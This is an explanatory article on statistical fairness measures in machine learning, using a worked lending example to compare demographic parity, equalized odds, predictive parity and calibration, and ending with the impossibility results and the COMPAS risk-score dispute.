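# Fairness Measures and Constraints in Machine Learning, and Their Limits

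## Predictions, groups and the two kinds of error

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated predictions treat different social groups and how to change that treatment when it seems unjust. Banks predict who will repay a loan, employers predict who will do well in a job, and some American courts consult predictions of re-arrest before deciding whom to hold until trial. Psychometricians have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests are fair predictors of later performance, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues recount in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). Many computer scientists took up the subject after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants.

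A common response is to measure the difference in treatment and limit it while training or running the system. The measure is usually based on counts of decisions or mistakes in each group. Understanding it requires knowing how a model reaches a decision and how that decision can be wrong.

### From past loans to a decision

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with its past borrowers. For each one, it has features, such as income and credit history, and a label that records the outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns a person's features into a score between 0 and 1. Training looks for the numbers that make the scores fit the labels best, as measured by the loss. A simple loss is the squared difference between score and label. For a borrower who repaid, a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds 0.64.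 The training program sums these amounts over all past borrowers and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the total.

With unlimited data, the score that minimises squared loss is the true frequency of repayment among people with the same features, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the *Classification* chapter of their fairness textbook. A score of 0.7 then means that seven in ten applicants with the same features repay, but it gives no way to tell which ones will.

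The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving everyone whose score exceeds it. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender c₁, and turning away a good customer costs c₂ in lost profit. For an applicant with score s, approval has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c₁ and refusal an expected cost of s × c₂, so approval is cheaper whenever s is above c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If the two costs are equal, the threshold is one half. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one, the threshold rises to 0.8. This calculation leaves out the harm to applicants unless someone adds it, and that harm differs from person to person. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations count every wrongful refusal alike, whether the loan was for an education or for a holiday home.

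The loss does not include group membership. If nine in ten past borrowers belong to one group, they contribute nine-tenths of the terms in the sum, and training can reach a low total with scores that fit the remaining tenth badly. A credit model can therefore be highly accurate on average and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants, a possibility that Ferrara raises in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). A better fit would not fix every problem, because the label is only what someone recorded. In court tools, the label is typically re-arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who offends.

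### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups in a fairness check. The list of protected attributes usually comes from law. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies the Act through its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under this rule, age is the only item on the list that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, and it may not count against an elderly applicant.

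A model can discriminate by race even when race is not among its inputs, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Researchers call the mistaken idea that leaving race out prevents this "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) mentions ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, and adds that the length of someone's credit history could stand in for age.

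A model can infer a removed attribute from many weak proxies, even if none of them is strong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. Such visits are useless alone for guessing a visitor's gender, but useful when combined with hundreds of other weak clues in a browsing history. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many normally distributed features, which are independent of one another within each group. The best guess at a person's group is right about 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from 100 and 98% from 400. If group membership helps to predict the label, training will tend to produce a model that infers it from these features, since doing so lowers the loss. The resulting model can be practically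 the same as one trained with the attribute included.

How much a deleted attribute still influences predictions depends on the other inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates 5,000 people in two groups with the same distribution of ability to repay. Repayment depends on ability and modestly on group, and a stand-in for ZIP code correlates with both. A model with all three inputs predicts repayment 10.5 percentage points more often for one group than for the other, which matches the real gap. A model with only the ZIP-code variable produces a gap of 14.7 points. The course text attributes the wider gap to the missing group variable, but the second model also lacks the measure of ability, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of removing group membership. In the same simulation, a model that lost only group membership would show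 a gap of roughly 4 points, so deleting the attribute would reduce its influence but not eliminate it.

Evidence from real loans suggests that deleting race and gender from a model's inputs can also hurt people it might seem to protect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform whose model leaves out both. They reasoned that if the platform priced risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. The team traced these gaps at least partly to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the inputs would correct both errors but break US lending law. The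 diagnosis is somewhat indirect because the platform withheld its own risk scores, so the team trained a substitute on the same inputs, and because the borrowers' race and gender were estimated from their names. Even so, the platform appears to have charged women more than their risk warranted while using a model that ignored gender.

Developers can also delete the proxies. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, describes this as usual practice but notes that it makes the model less accurate. Proxies are also hard to find. A yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for a handful of its members may correlate only slightly with membership overall, yet each "yes" identifies a member with certainty. Free text makes the search harder still. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested language models that set interest rates and found that the name of a university,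 substituted for the applicant's stated race, activated the same internal layers as the explicit mention of race.

Since July 2026, the CFPB has read the Act as prohibiting neutral criteria only when someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Two organisations sued in October to restore the older reading, which also covered unjustified discriminatory effects, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Whatever the courts decide, a list of a model's inputs is not enough to show how it treats two groups, so one has to count its decisions for each.

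### A lending example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the same lender. Of these applicants, 500 from A and 300 from B would repay. The lender's model and threshold give these results.

| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Refused | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
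|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Refused | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Here "positive" means the good outcome, which is repayment for the label and approval for the decision. Work on loan default often makes default the positive label instead, which swaps the names of the two kinds of error. With repayment as positive, a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. This happens to 100 people in A and 60 in B, and the person refused bears most of the harm. A false positive is a loan to someone who does not repay, and there are 100 of these in A and 140 in B. The lender loses money on them, and the borrower may also end up with a damaged credit record.

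Five rates summarise each table.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would repay ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 380/1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 100/500 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% |
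| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 400/500 = 80% | 240/380 ≈ 63% |

An applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in either group, and one who would not repay has a 20% chance. Applicants from B still get loans less often, and default more often when they do, because only 30% of them would repay, compared with 50% in A. The selection rate is the true positive rate times the share of repayers plus the false positive rate times the share of non-repayers, which comes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 in A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 in B. Overall accuracy does not show these differences, since the lender decides correctly on 800 people in each group. It also does not show the mix of errors, which the tables do: half of the lender's mistakes in A are wrongful refusals, compared with fewer than a third in B.

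A real lender could not fill in these tables completely, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". The lender would know how many approved applicants repaid, but it would know only the totals for refused applicants, 500 and 620. It could calculate the selection rate and the precision from those figures. The base rate and both error rates also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to estimate them, for instance by assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar records. In this example, the missing numbers are assumed.

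### The task in symbols, and the choices it leaves open

A fairness constraint adds a condition to ordinary training. Write f for a model, L(f) for its average loss and g(f) for a discrimination statistic, a number computed from the model's predictions that grows as the groups' treatment diverges. The task is then to

minimise L(f) subject to g(f) ≤ ε,

where ε, the tolerance, is the largest value of g that anyone will accept. In words: among all the models whose measured unfairness is small enough, find the one that predicts best.

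Let g be the gap between the two selection rates. In the lending example, g is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12, so the lender's current decisions satisfy a tolerance of 0.15 but violate one of 0.05. To meet the stricter limit without refusing anyone it now approves, the lender would have to approve at least 70 more people in B. Only 60 of the people it now refuses in B would repay, so at least 10 of the new borrowers would default, even if the lender could predict repayment perfectly. If g is instead the gap between the true positive rates, it is zero, and the same decisions satisfy any tolerance.

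Choosing the right one of these statistics takes more than mathematics. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that comparing people with the same outcome suits the viewpoint of the people being judged, while comparing people with the same decision suits that of the decision-maker, who knows the decision before the outcome. For example, someone in group B who would repay a loan might care about the true positive rate, and the lender about precision.

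People must also choose the groups. A model can pass a check by race and a separate check by sex while Black women fare badly, and broad categories can hide differences within them. Computing g requires knowing which group each person in the data belongs to, even if the finished model never takes the attribute as an input. US lenders are generally not allowed to collect that information, so the platform that Coots and colleagues audited had to work with guesses from names. A lender that relies on such guesses can limit only an estimate of g.

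For the tolerance ε, Ferrara describes a standard practice of computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, often taken from US hiring guidelines. The optimisation provides no basis for choosing that cut-off over another. A smaller ε leaves fewer models to choose from, so the lowest achievable loss either stays the same or rises, and somebody has to decide how large a rise is acceptable.

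Engineers can enforce the limit by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss, imposing the limit as a hard condition during training, or adjusting the model's decisions after training, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds require a lender to know an applicant's group and use it in the decision, which US lending law prohibits for race and sex.

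## Turning a fairness definition into a number

Most of the statistics researchers now use to measure fairness date from the 1970s. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring and in federally funded education, psychometricians began to ask whether standardised tests were fair to Black applicants, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In the late 1960s, Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little such bias. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test, and proposed selecting from each group in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal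 precision without endorsing it. Petersen and Novick added what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Research on these criteria then largely stopped, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

Computer scientists developed similar statistics while studying databases. In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini studied how to find discriminatory rules in records of past decisions, such as a tendency to refuse car loans to Black applicants. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they calculated the degree of discrimination from a table of groups and decisions, and tested whether chance could explain it. By 2010, other researchers had used such numbers to change how a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, chooses its questions, so that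 its decisions would discriminate less. The difference between selection rates was the most popular measure in this early work, according to Žliobaitė (2015) in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Let D be the decision (1 for approval), Y the label (1 for repayment), S the score and G the group. The expression P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the lender approves. The condition after the bar restricts the calculation to people who meet it.

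In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of proposed fairness definitions to three basic conditions. Each requires two quantities to be statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

Independence requires the decision to be independent of the group. For a yes-or-no decision, this is demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).

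The formula for demographic parity does not contain the label, so it is easy to satisfy with poor decisions. The textbook describes a company that hires at the same rate in two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the people it hires carelessly will tend to perform worse, which gives their group a poor track record.

Separation requires the decision to be independent of the group among people with the same label. For a yes-or-no decision, this is equalized odds, which consists of two equations:

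P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).

Equal opportunity keeps only the equalized odds equation for Y = 1, so it compares true positive rates and ignores false positive rates. Both definitions allow a lender to approve fewer people in a group where fewer would repay. Both also rely on the label to measure who deserves approval, which is a weakness if the label reflects past injustice.

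Sufficiency swaps the roles of label and decision. Among people with the same decision, or the same score, the label must be independent of the group. Applied to approved applicants, this gives predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

Full sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision also requires refused applicants to have the same repayment rate in every group. For scores, the condition must hold at every value s. Calibration within groups goes slightly further and requires the score to equal the repayment rate:

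P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s, for every score s and every group a.

The extra requirement is small. If, in every group, 60% of the people who score 0.7 repay, the lender can change that score to 0.6. Ordinary training often comes close to calibration within groups without any constraint, if the model can tell the groups apart. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups.

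### The lending example, measured

The simplest ways to turn any of these equations into a discrimination statistic are to subtract one side from the other or to divide the smaller side by the larger. The results for the lender with 1,000 applicants from each group are below.

| Definition | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
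| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| | False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

The lender is perfectly fair by equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity, but not by demographic parity or predictive parity. No lending policy could close all of these gaps at once, because the base rates differ.

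The two failures also favour different groups, which a statistic that records only the size of each gap would not show. The gap in selection rates suggests that the lender should approve more people in B, while the gap in precision suggests that it is already taking greater risks in B than in A. Thorndike's criterion supports the second reading. The lender makes 500 loans in A, where 500 people would repay, and 380 in B, where only 300 would. That is 1 loan per repayer in A and 1.27 in B, so A is worse off by this measure.

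In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) found a similar mixture in real data. They trained a simple standard model on the German Credit Dataset, a widely used collection of 1,000 loan applications, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Precision was almost the same for the two groups (0.73 for men and 0.74 for women), and the true positive rate was 0.86 for both. But the model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, including 70% of the men and 55% of the women whose credit was actually bad.

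Verma and Rubin counted the six-point gap in selection rates as a failure and a three-point gap in overall accuracy as a pass, without stating a tolerance. Someone who divided the two selection rates instead would get 0.93 and might well pass the model on demographic parity too. Because these verdicts depend so much on judgement, it helps to see several statistics together. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports the gaps for both demographic parity and equalized odds in every domain it tests, because a single metric can obscure the trade-off between them.

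### Difference or ratio

Whether a lender passes a fairness test can depend on whether the test subtracts selection rates or divides them. *Classification* gives two ways to set a tolerance for demographic parity. The first allows the rates to differ by at most ε. The second requires the lower rate divided by the higher to be at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the lender passes the first test because its rates differ by only 0.12, but fails the second because their ratio is 0.76, which is below 0.8. The four-fifths rule in US hiring uses the same 0.8 cut-off.

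The difference and the ratio diverge most when approvals are rare. Suppose a scholarship programme selects 2% of the applicants from one group and 1% from another. The difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5, because applicants from the first group are twice as likely to be selected. A tolerance of 0.05 on the difference would be useless here, because the gap would be only 0.02 even if the programme rejected everyone in the second group.

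*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) prefers ratios to differences because, when two models are each half as good for the worst-off group as for the best-off, a ratio rates them equally, while a difference favours the one that performs worse overall. Žliobaitė came to the opposite conclusion after testing several measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. At low approval rates, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination where there was almost none.

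Žliobaitė recommends a compromise called the normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall approval rate. If the two groups of scholarship applicants are equal in size, the programme selects 1.5% of all applicants. Giving every scholarship to the first group would produce rates of 3% and 0%, so the actual gap of one point is a third of the maximum. For the lender, the same calculation gives 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.14. The correction also matters when approvals are common. If 90% of applicants belong to the protected group and the lender approves 90% of all applicants, the plain difference cannot exceed about 11 points, even if everyone refused is in the protected group.

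Unlike the size of a difference, a ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. The scholarship programme rejects 98% of one group and 99% of the other, a ratio of 0.99. The lender refuses 50% of A and 62% of B, a ratio of 0.81, so it would pass a cut-off of 0.8 on refusals but fail it on approvals.

Legal systems favor different measures. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (2012), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini note that UK law mentions the difference, that the EU's Court of Justice has given more weight to the ratio of refusals, and that US courts mainly use the ratio of approvals. To see how much the choice matters, they extracted possible cases of discrimination from the German credit data and listed the 1,000 most serious by each measure. The lists based on the two ratios overlapped least. A ratio of 2.1 was enough to get onto the refusals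 list, but the approvals list left out a case in which the protected group was almost eight times as likely as others to be refused. Such cases arise where refusals are rare. For example, refusal rates of 16% and 2% have a ratio of 8, but the matching approval rates, 84% and 98%, have a ratio of 0.86.

The right form depends on the purpose. A regulator can use the difference to see how many more people a change would help, such as ten more scholarships for every thousand applicants in the second group. An applicant might care more about the ratio, which compares their chances with someone else's.

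### More than two groups

With three or more groups, several gaps have to be combined into one number. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* that there is no consensus on how to combine them. Suppose the lender also has 100 applicants from group C and approves 20 of them. The selection rates are then 0.50 in A, 0.38 in B and 0.20 in C.

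| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from A, weighted by group size | (1,000 × 0.12 + 100 × 0.30) ÷ 1,100 | 0.14 |
| Average gap from A, equal weights | (0.12 + 0.30) ÷ 2 | 0.21 |
| Average gap over all pairs | (0.12 + 0.30 + 0.18) ÷ 3 | 0.20 |
| Average deviation from the mean rate of 0.36 | (0.14 + 0.02 + 0.16) ÷ 3 | 0.11 |
| Largest gap | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 |

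With a tolerance of 0.15, the lender would pass on both the size-weighted average and the average deviation, even though applicants from C have less than half the chance of approval that applicants from A have. Because C is small, it barely affects the weighted average. Even if the lender refused everyone in C, that average would rise only to 0.155. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists the option of comparing A with all other applicants pooled, which has the same weakness.

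Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If the lender approved 53% of B, three points more than A, the weighted sum would be 1,000 × (−0.03) + 100 × 0.30, which is zero. When Nakamoto and colleagues compare candidate models, they avoid this by counting a group's gap as zero whenever the group does better than the reference group.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that the largest gap and the average over pairs both equal the ordinary gap when there are only two groups. The average deviation is half that gap, because each group's rate lies half a gap from their mean, so the original lending example scores 0.06 instead of 0.12. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) use the average deviation to compare training methods in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. For equalized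 odds, their formula also averages over the two labels. The model that Verma and Rubin tested had a 15-point gap in false positive rates and none in true positive rates, so it would score 0.0375. That score is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the 15-point gap is not, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

Žliobaitė, after talking to legal experts, recommends reporting the largest gap. This protects small groups better because other groups can't dilute the result. *M²FGB* (2025) describes an alternative that measures only how the worst-off group fares, because closer rates are not necessarily better for anyone. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues for giving experts each group's value, with its margin of error, instead of any difference or ratio. Separate values suit an audit, but a training program needs a single number to limit.

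Merging outcomes can hide as much disparity as merging groups can. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, which extends the standard measures to decisions with more than two outcomes. Suppose a lender offers a full loan to 40% of each group. In group A, another 50% get a smaller loan and 10% get nothing. In group B, 10% get a smaller loan and 50% get nothing. A check that compares full loans with all other outcomes would find no gap between the groups.

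### Scores, numeric predictions and losses

Checking calibration requires scores, which the lending tables do not include. Suppose the lender gives every approved applicant a score of 0.73 and every refused applicant a score of 0.14. These are the actual repayment rates among all approved and all refused applicants, so the scores are calibrated for the applicants as a whole, but not within each group. Of the people who score 0.73, 80% repay in A and 63% in B. Of those who score 0.14, 20% would repay in A and about 10% in B. On average, the scores are 0.065 too low for members of A and 0.065 too high for members of B.

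Subtracting one of these average errors from the other gives a statistic that also works for numeric predictions, such as a grade or an income:

average of (prediction − outcome) in group a, minus the same average in group b.

For the lender, this has an absolute value of 0.13. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) used the measure in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* to compare errors in predicted university grades for men and women, with a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. The measure is close to Cleary's idea of a biased test, and it has two limitations. First, errors within a group can cancel, so if a model's predictions are a full grade too high for half the women and a full grade too low for the other half, the average error for women is zero. Second, Žliobaitė notes that the measure treats recorded outcomes as correct. If past managers underpaid women, a model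 that predicts those salaries perfectly has no error in either group.

Another option is to compare the average loss in each group. Kliachkin and colleagues do this in training because the loss changes smoothly as the model's numbers change, whereas a selection rate stays still until somebody crosses the threshold and then jumps. They write the constraint as

average loss in group a − average loss in group b ≤ ε,

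and obtain a version of equal opportunity by including only people with a positive label. With the two scores above and squared loss, the lender's average loss is 0.164 in A and 0.147 in B. The gap is 0.017, although the lender decides correctly for 80% of the people in each group. Among people who would repay, the average loss is 0.206 in both groups, in line with the equal true positive rates.

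Two groups can have equal true positive rates and unequal losses, or the reverse. For example, raising an applicant's score from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the loss if the applicant repays, but does not change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. For equalized odds, Kliachkin and colleagues add the loss gap among people with a positive label to the loss gap among people with a negative label. The formula keeps the signs, so a loss gap against one group's repayers can offset a gap in favour of its non-repayers.

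### Gaps that one threshold does not show

The selection rate, both error rates and precision all depend on the lender's threshold. Suppose the lender in the original example scores applicants from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold of 0.5. It approves 400 of the 500 repayers in A and 240 of the 300 in B, so the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Suppose also that 300 of those 400 people in A score above 0.8, but only 90 of the 240 in B do. If bad loans became four times as costly as missed good ones, the lender would raise its threshold to 0.8. The true positive rates would fall to 60% in A and 30% in B, creating a 30-point gap without any change to the model. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that developers sometimes train models to be fair only at the default threshold of 0.5.

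The German credit model illustrates the problem with real applicants. Its precision was nearly equal for men and women, so it passed predictive parity. But among applicants it marked as bad risks, 51% of the men and 37% of the women actually had good credit. Low scores therefore meant different things for men and women, which would have mattered to a lender with a lower threshold.

Some measures use the scores directly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that if the distribution of scores is the same in every group, demographic parity holds at any shared threshold. Nakamoto and colleagues replace the true positive rate with the average score among people whose label is positive. This average does not depend on a threshold and is easier to use in training, but equal averages are a weaker guarantee than equal distributions. If everyone who repays in one group scores 0.6, while half of those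 who repay in another score 0.2 and half score 1.0, the averages match. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the lender would approve everyone who repays in the first group and only half of those in the second. A lender that expects to change its threshold can instead calculate the gap at every threshold it might use and apply the tolerance to the largest gap.

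## Choosing a definition when they cannot all hold

The lender in the running example satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. A better model would not remove this tension, because the rates these definitions compare depend arithmetically on the base rate. Chouldechova (2017) derived an equation for this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

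### One equation, four rates

Let p be a group's base rate. The share of the group that is approved and repays is p × the true positive rate. The share that is approved and does not repay is (1 − p) × the false positive rate. Dividing the second share by the first gives the number of bad loans per good loan.

Precision gives the same number in another way. If 80% of approved applicants repay, there are 20 bad loans for every 80 good ones, or (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 bad loans per good loan. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

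false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate.

This equation only rearranges the counts, so it holds for any set of decisions that approves at least one repayer. For group A, it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, p / (1 − p) is 300/700 and the ratio of bad loans to good ones is 140/240, so it gives 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8 = 0.20. Both results match the tables.

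Suppose the lender wants B's precision to equal A's 0.8 while still approving 80% of B's repayers. Its false positive rate in B must fall to 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. It would still approve 240 repayers but only 60 non-repayers, instead of 140. Raising the threshold would not achieve this because it would turn away repayers too. The lender would need better information about applicants from B. The selection rate in B would fall from 0.38 to 0.30. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, would fall from 0.76 to 0.60.

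| Decisions in group B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Precision raised to match A | 0.80 | 0.086 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Perfect prediction in both groups | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Perfect prediction would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but violate demographic parity. The lender would approve exactly the 500 people in A and the 300 in B who would repay, so the impact ratio would again be 0.60. A group's selection rate equals its base rate p × its true positive rate ÷ its precision, so when two groups have the same true positive rate and precision, their selection rates differ in the same proportion as their base rates. To equalise selection rates, a lender with perfect foresight would have to refuse people in A who would repay or make loans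 in B that it knew would fail.

Chouldechova points out that a decision-maker can keep any two of the three equalities by giving up the third. The lender currently gives up equal precision. It could instead give up equal false positive rates, as in the second row of the table. Or it could keep precision at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.086 in both groups, but it would then approve only 34% of the repayers in A, compared with 80% in B.

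### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work out for two groups. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, then

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

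For the lender, the gap in approval rates is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, as a lottery would. Even if a small gap is allowed, the lender must become much worse at separating repayers from non-repayers. To reduce the gap to 0.05 while keeping equalized odds, it would have to cut the difference between its true and false positive rates from 0.60 to 0.25, for example by approving 50% of repayers and 25% of non-repayers.

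Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. The bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of each group's repayers. This means selecting 26% of the young non-repayers but only 10% of the experienced ones. Among those selected, 78% of the experienced workers would repay, compared with 23% of the young ones.

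Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold at once. The lender could in principle approve 300 people in each group, 240 of whom would repay. It would then approve 48% of the repayers in A and 80% of those in B.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equalized odds to scores: the groups must have equal average scores among people with a positive label, and also among people with a negative label. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect, meaning that people's features determine the outcome with certainty.

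The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who repay. For example, 100 people with a score of 0.7 have scores totalling 70, and 70 of them repay. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of non-repayers. For the lender's two groups,

500x + 500y = 500 in A, and

700x + 300y = 300 in B.

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and the second gives x = (3/7) × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The lender could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although such scores would be useless for choosing borrowers. More informative scores might also meet the conditions, depending on the data.

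The proof does not depend on where the scores come from. Raghavan (2024) stresses in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that it therefore applies to human judgement as much as to software.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If each condition holds to within a fraction ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than δ, or people with a positive label have an average score of at least 1 − δ in each group, where

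δ = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75).

With ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.20, so its repayers would need an average score of nearly 0.9. With ε = 0.05, δ is about 0.32, which is more than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts this lender. Near-perfect fairness on all three conditions is almost as demanding as perfect fairness, but the theorem does not rule out looser compromises.

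### The COMPAS dispute

These results appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when booked into jail, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years. The journalists counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

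Here the positive label is re-arrest and the positive decision is a higher-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-arrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not re-arrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not re-arrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
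| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, since a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white defendants. The company, now called equivant, blames statistical and technical errors for "a false conclusion of racial bias" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It also accused the journalists of neglecting the difference in base rates, which they denied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Other critics argued that a cut-off between 4 and 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained with a cut-off of 7. She also found that, among defendants who were not re-arrested,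 the odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

Both sides' figures could be right because they describe the same four counts in each group. Chouldechova's equation shows how they fit together. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three others:

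1.63 (base rates) × 0.85 (precision) × 1.38 (true positive rates) = 1.91.

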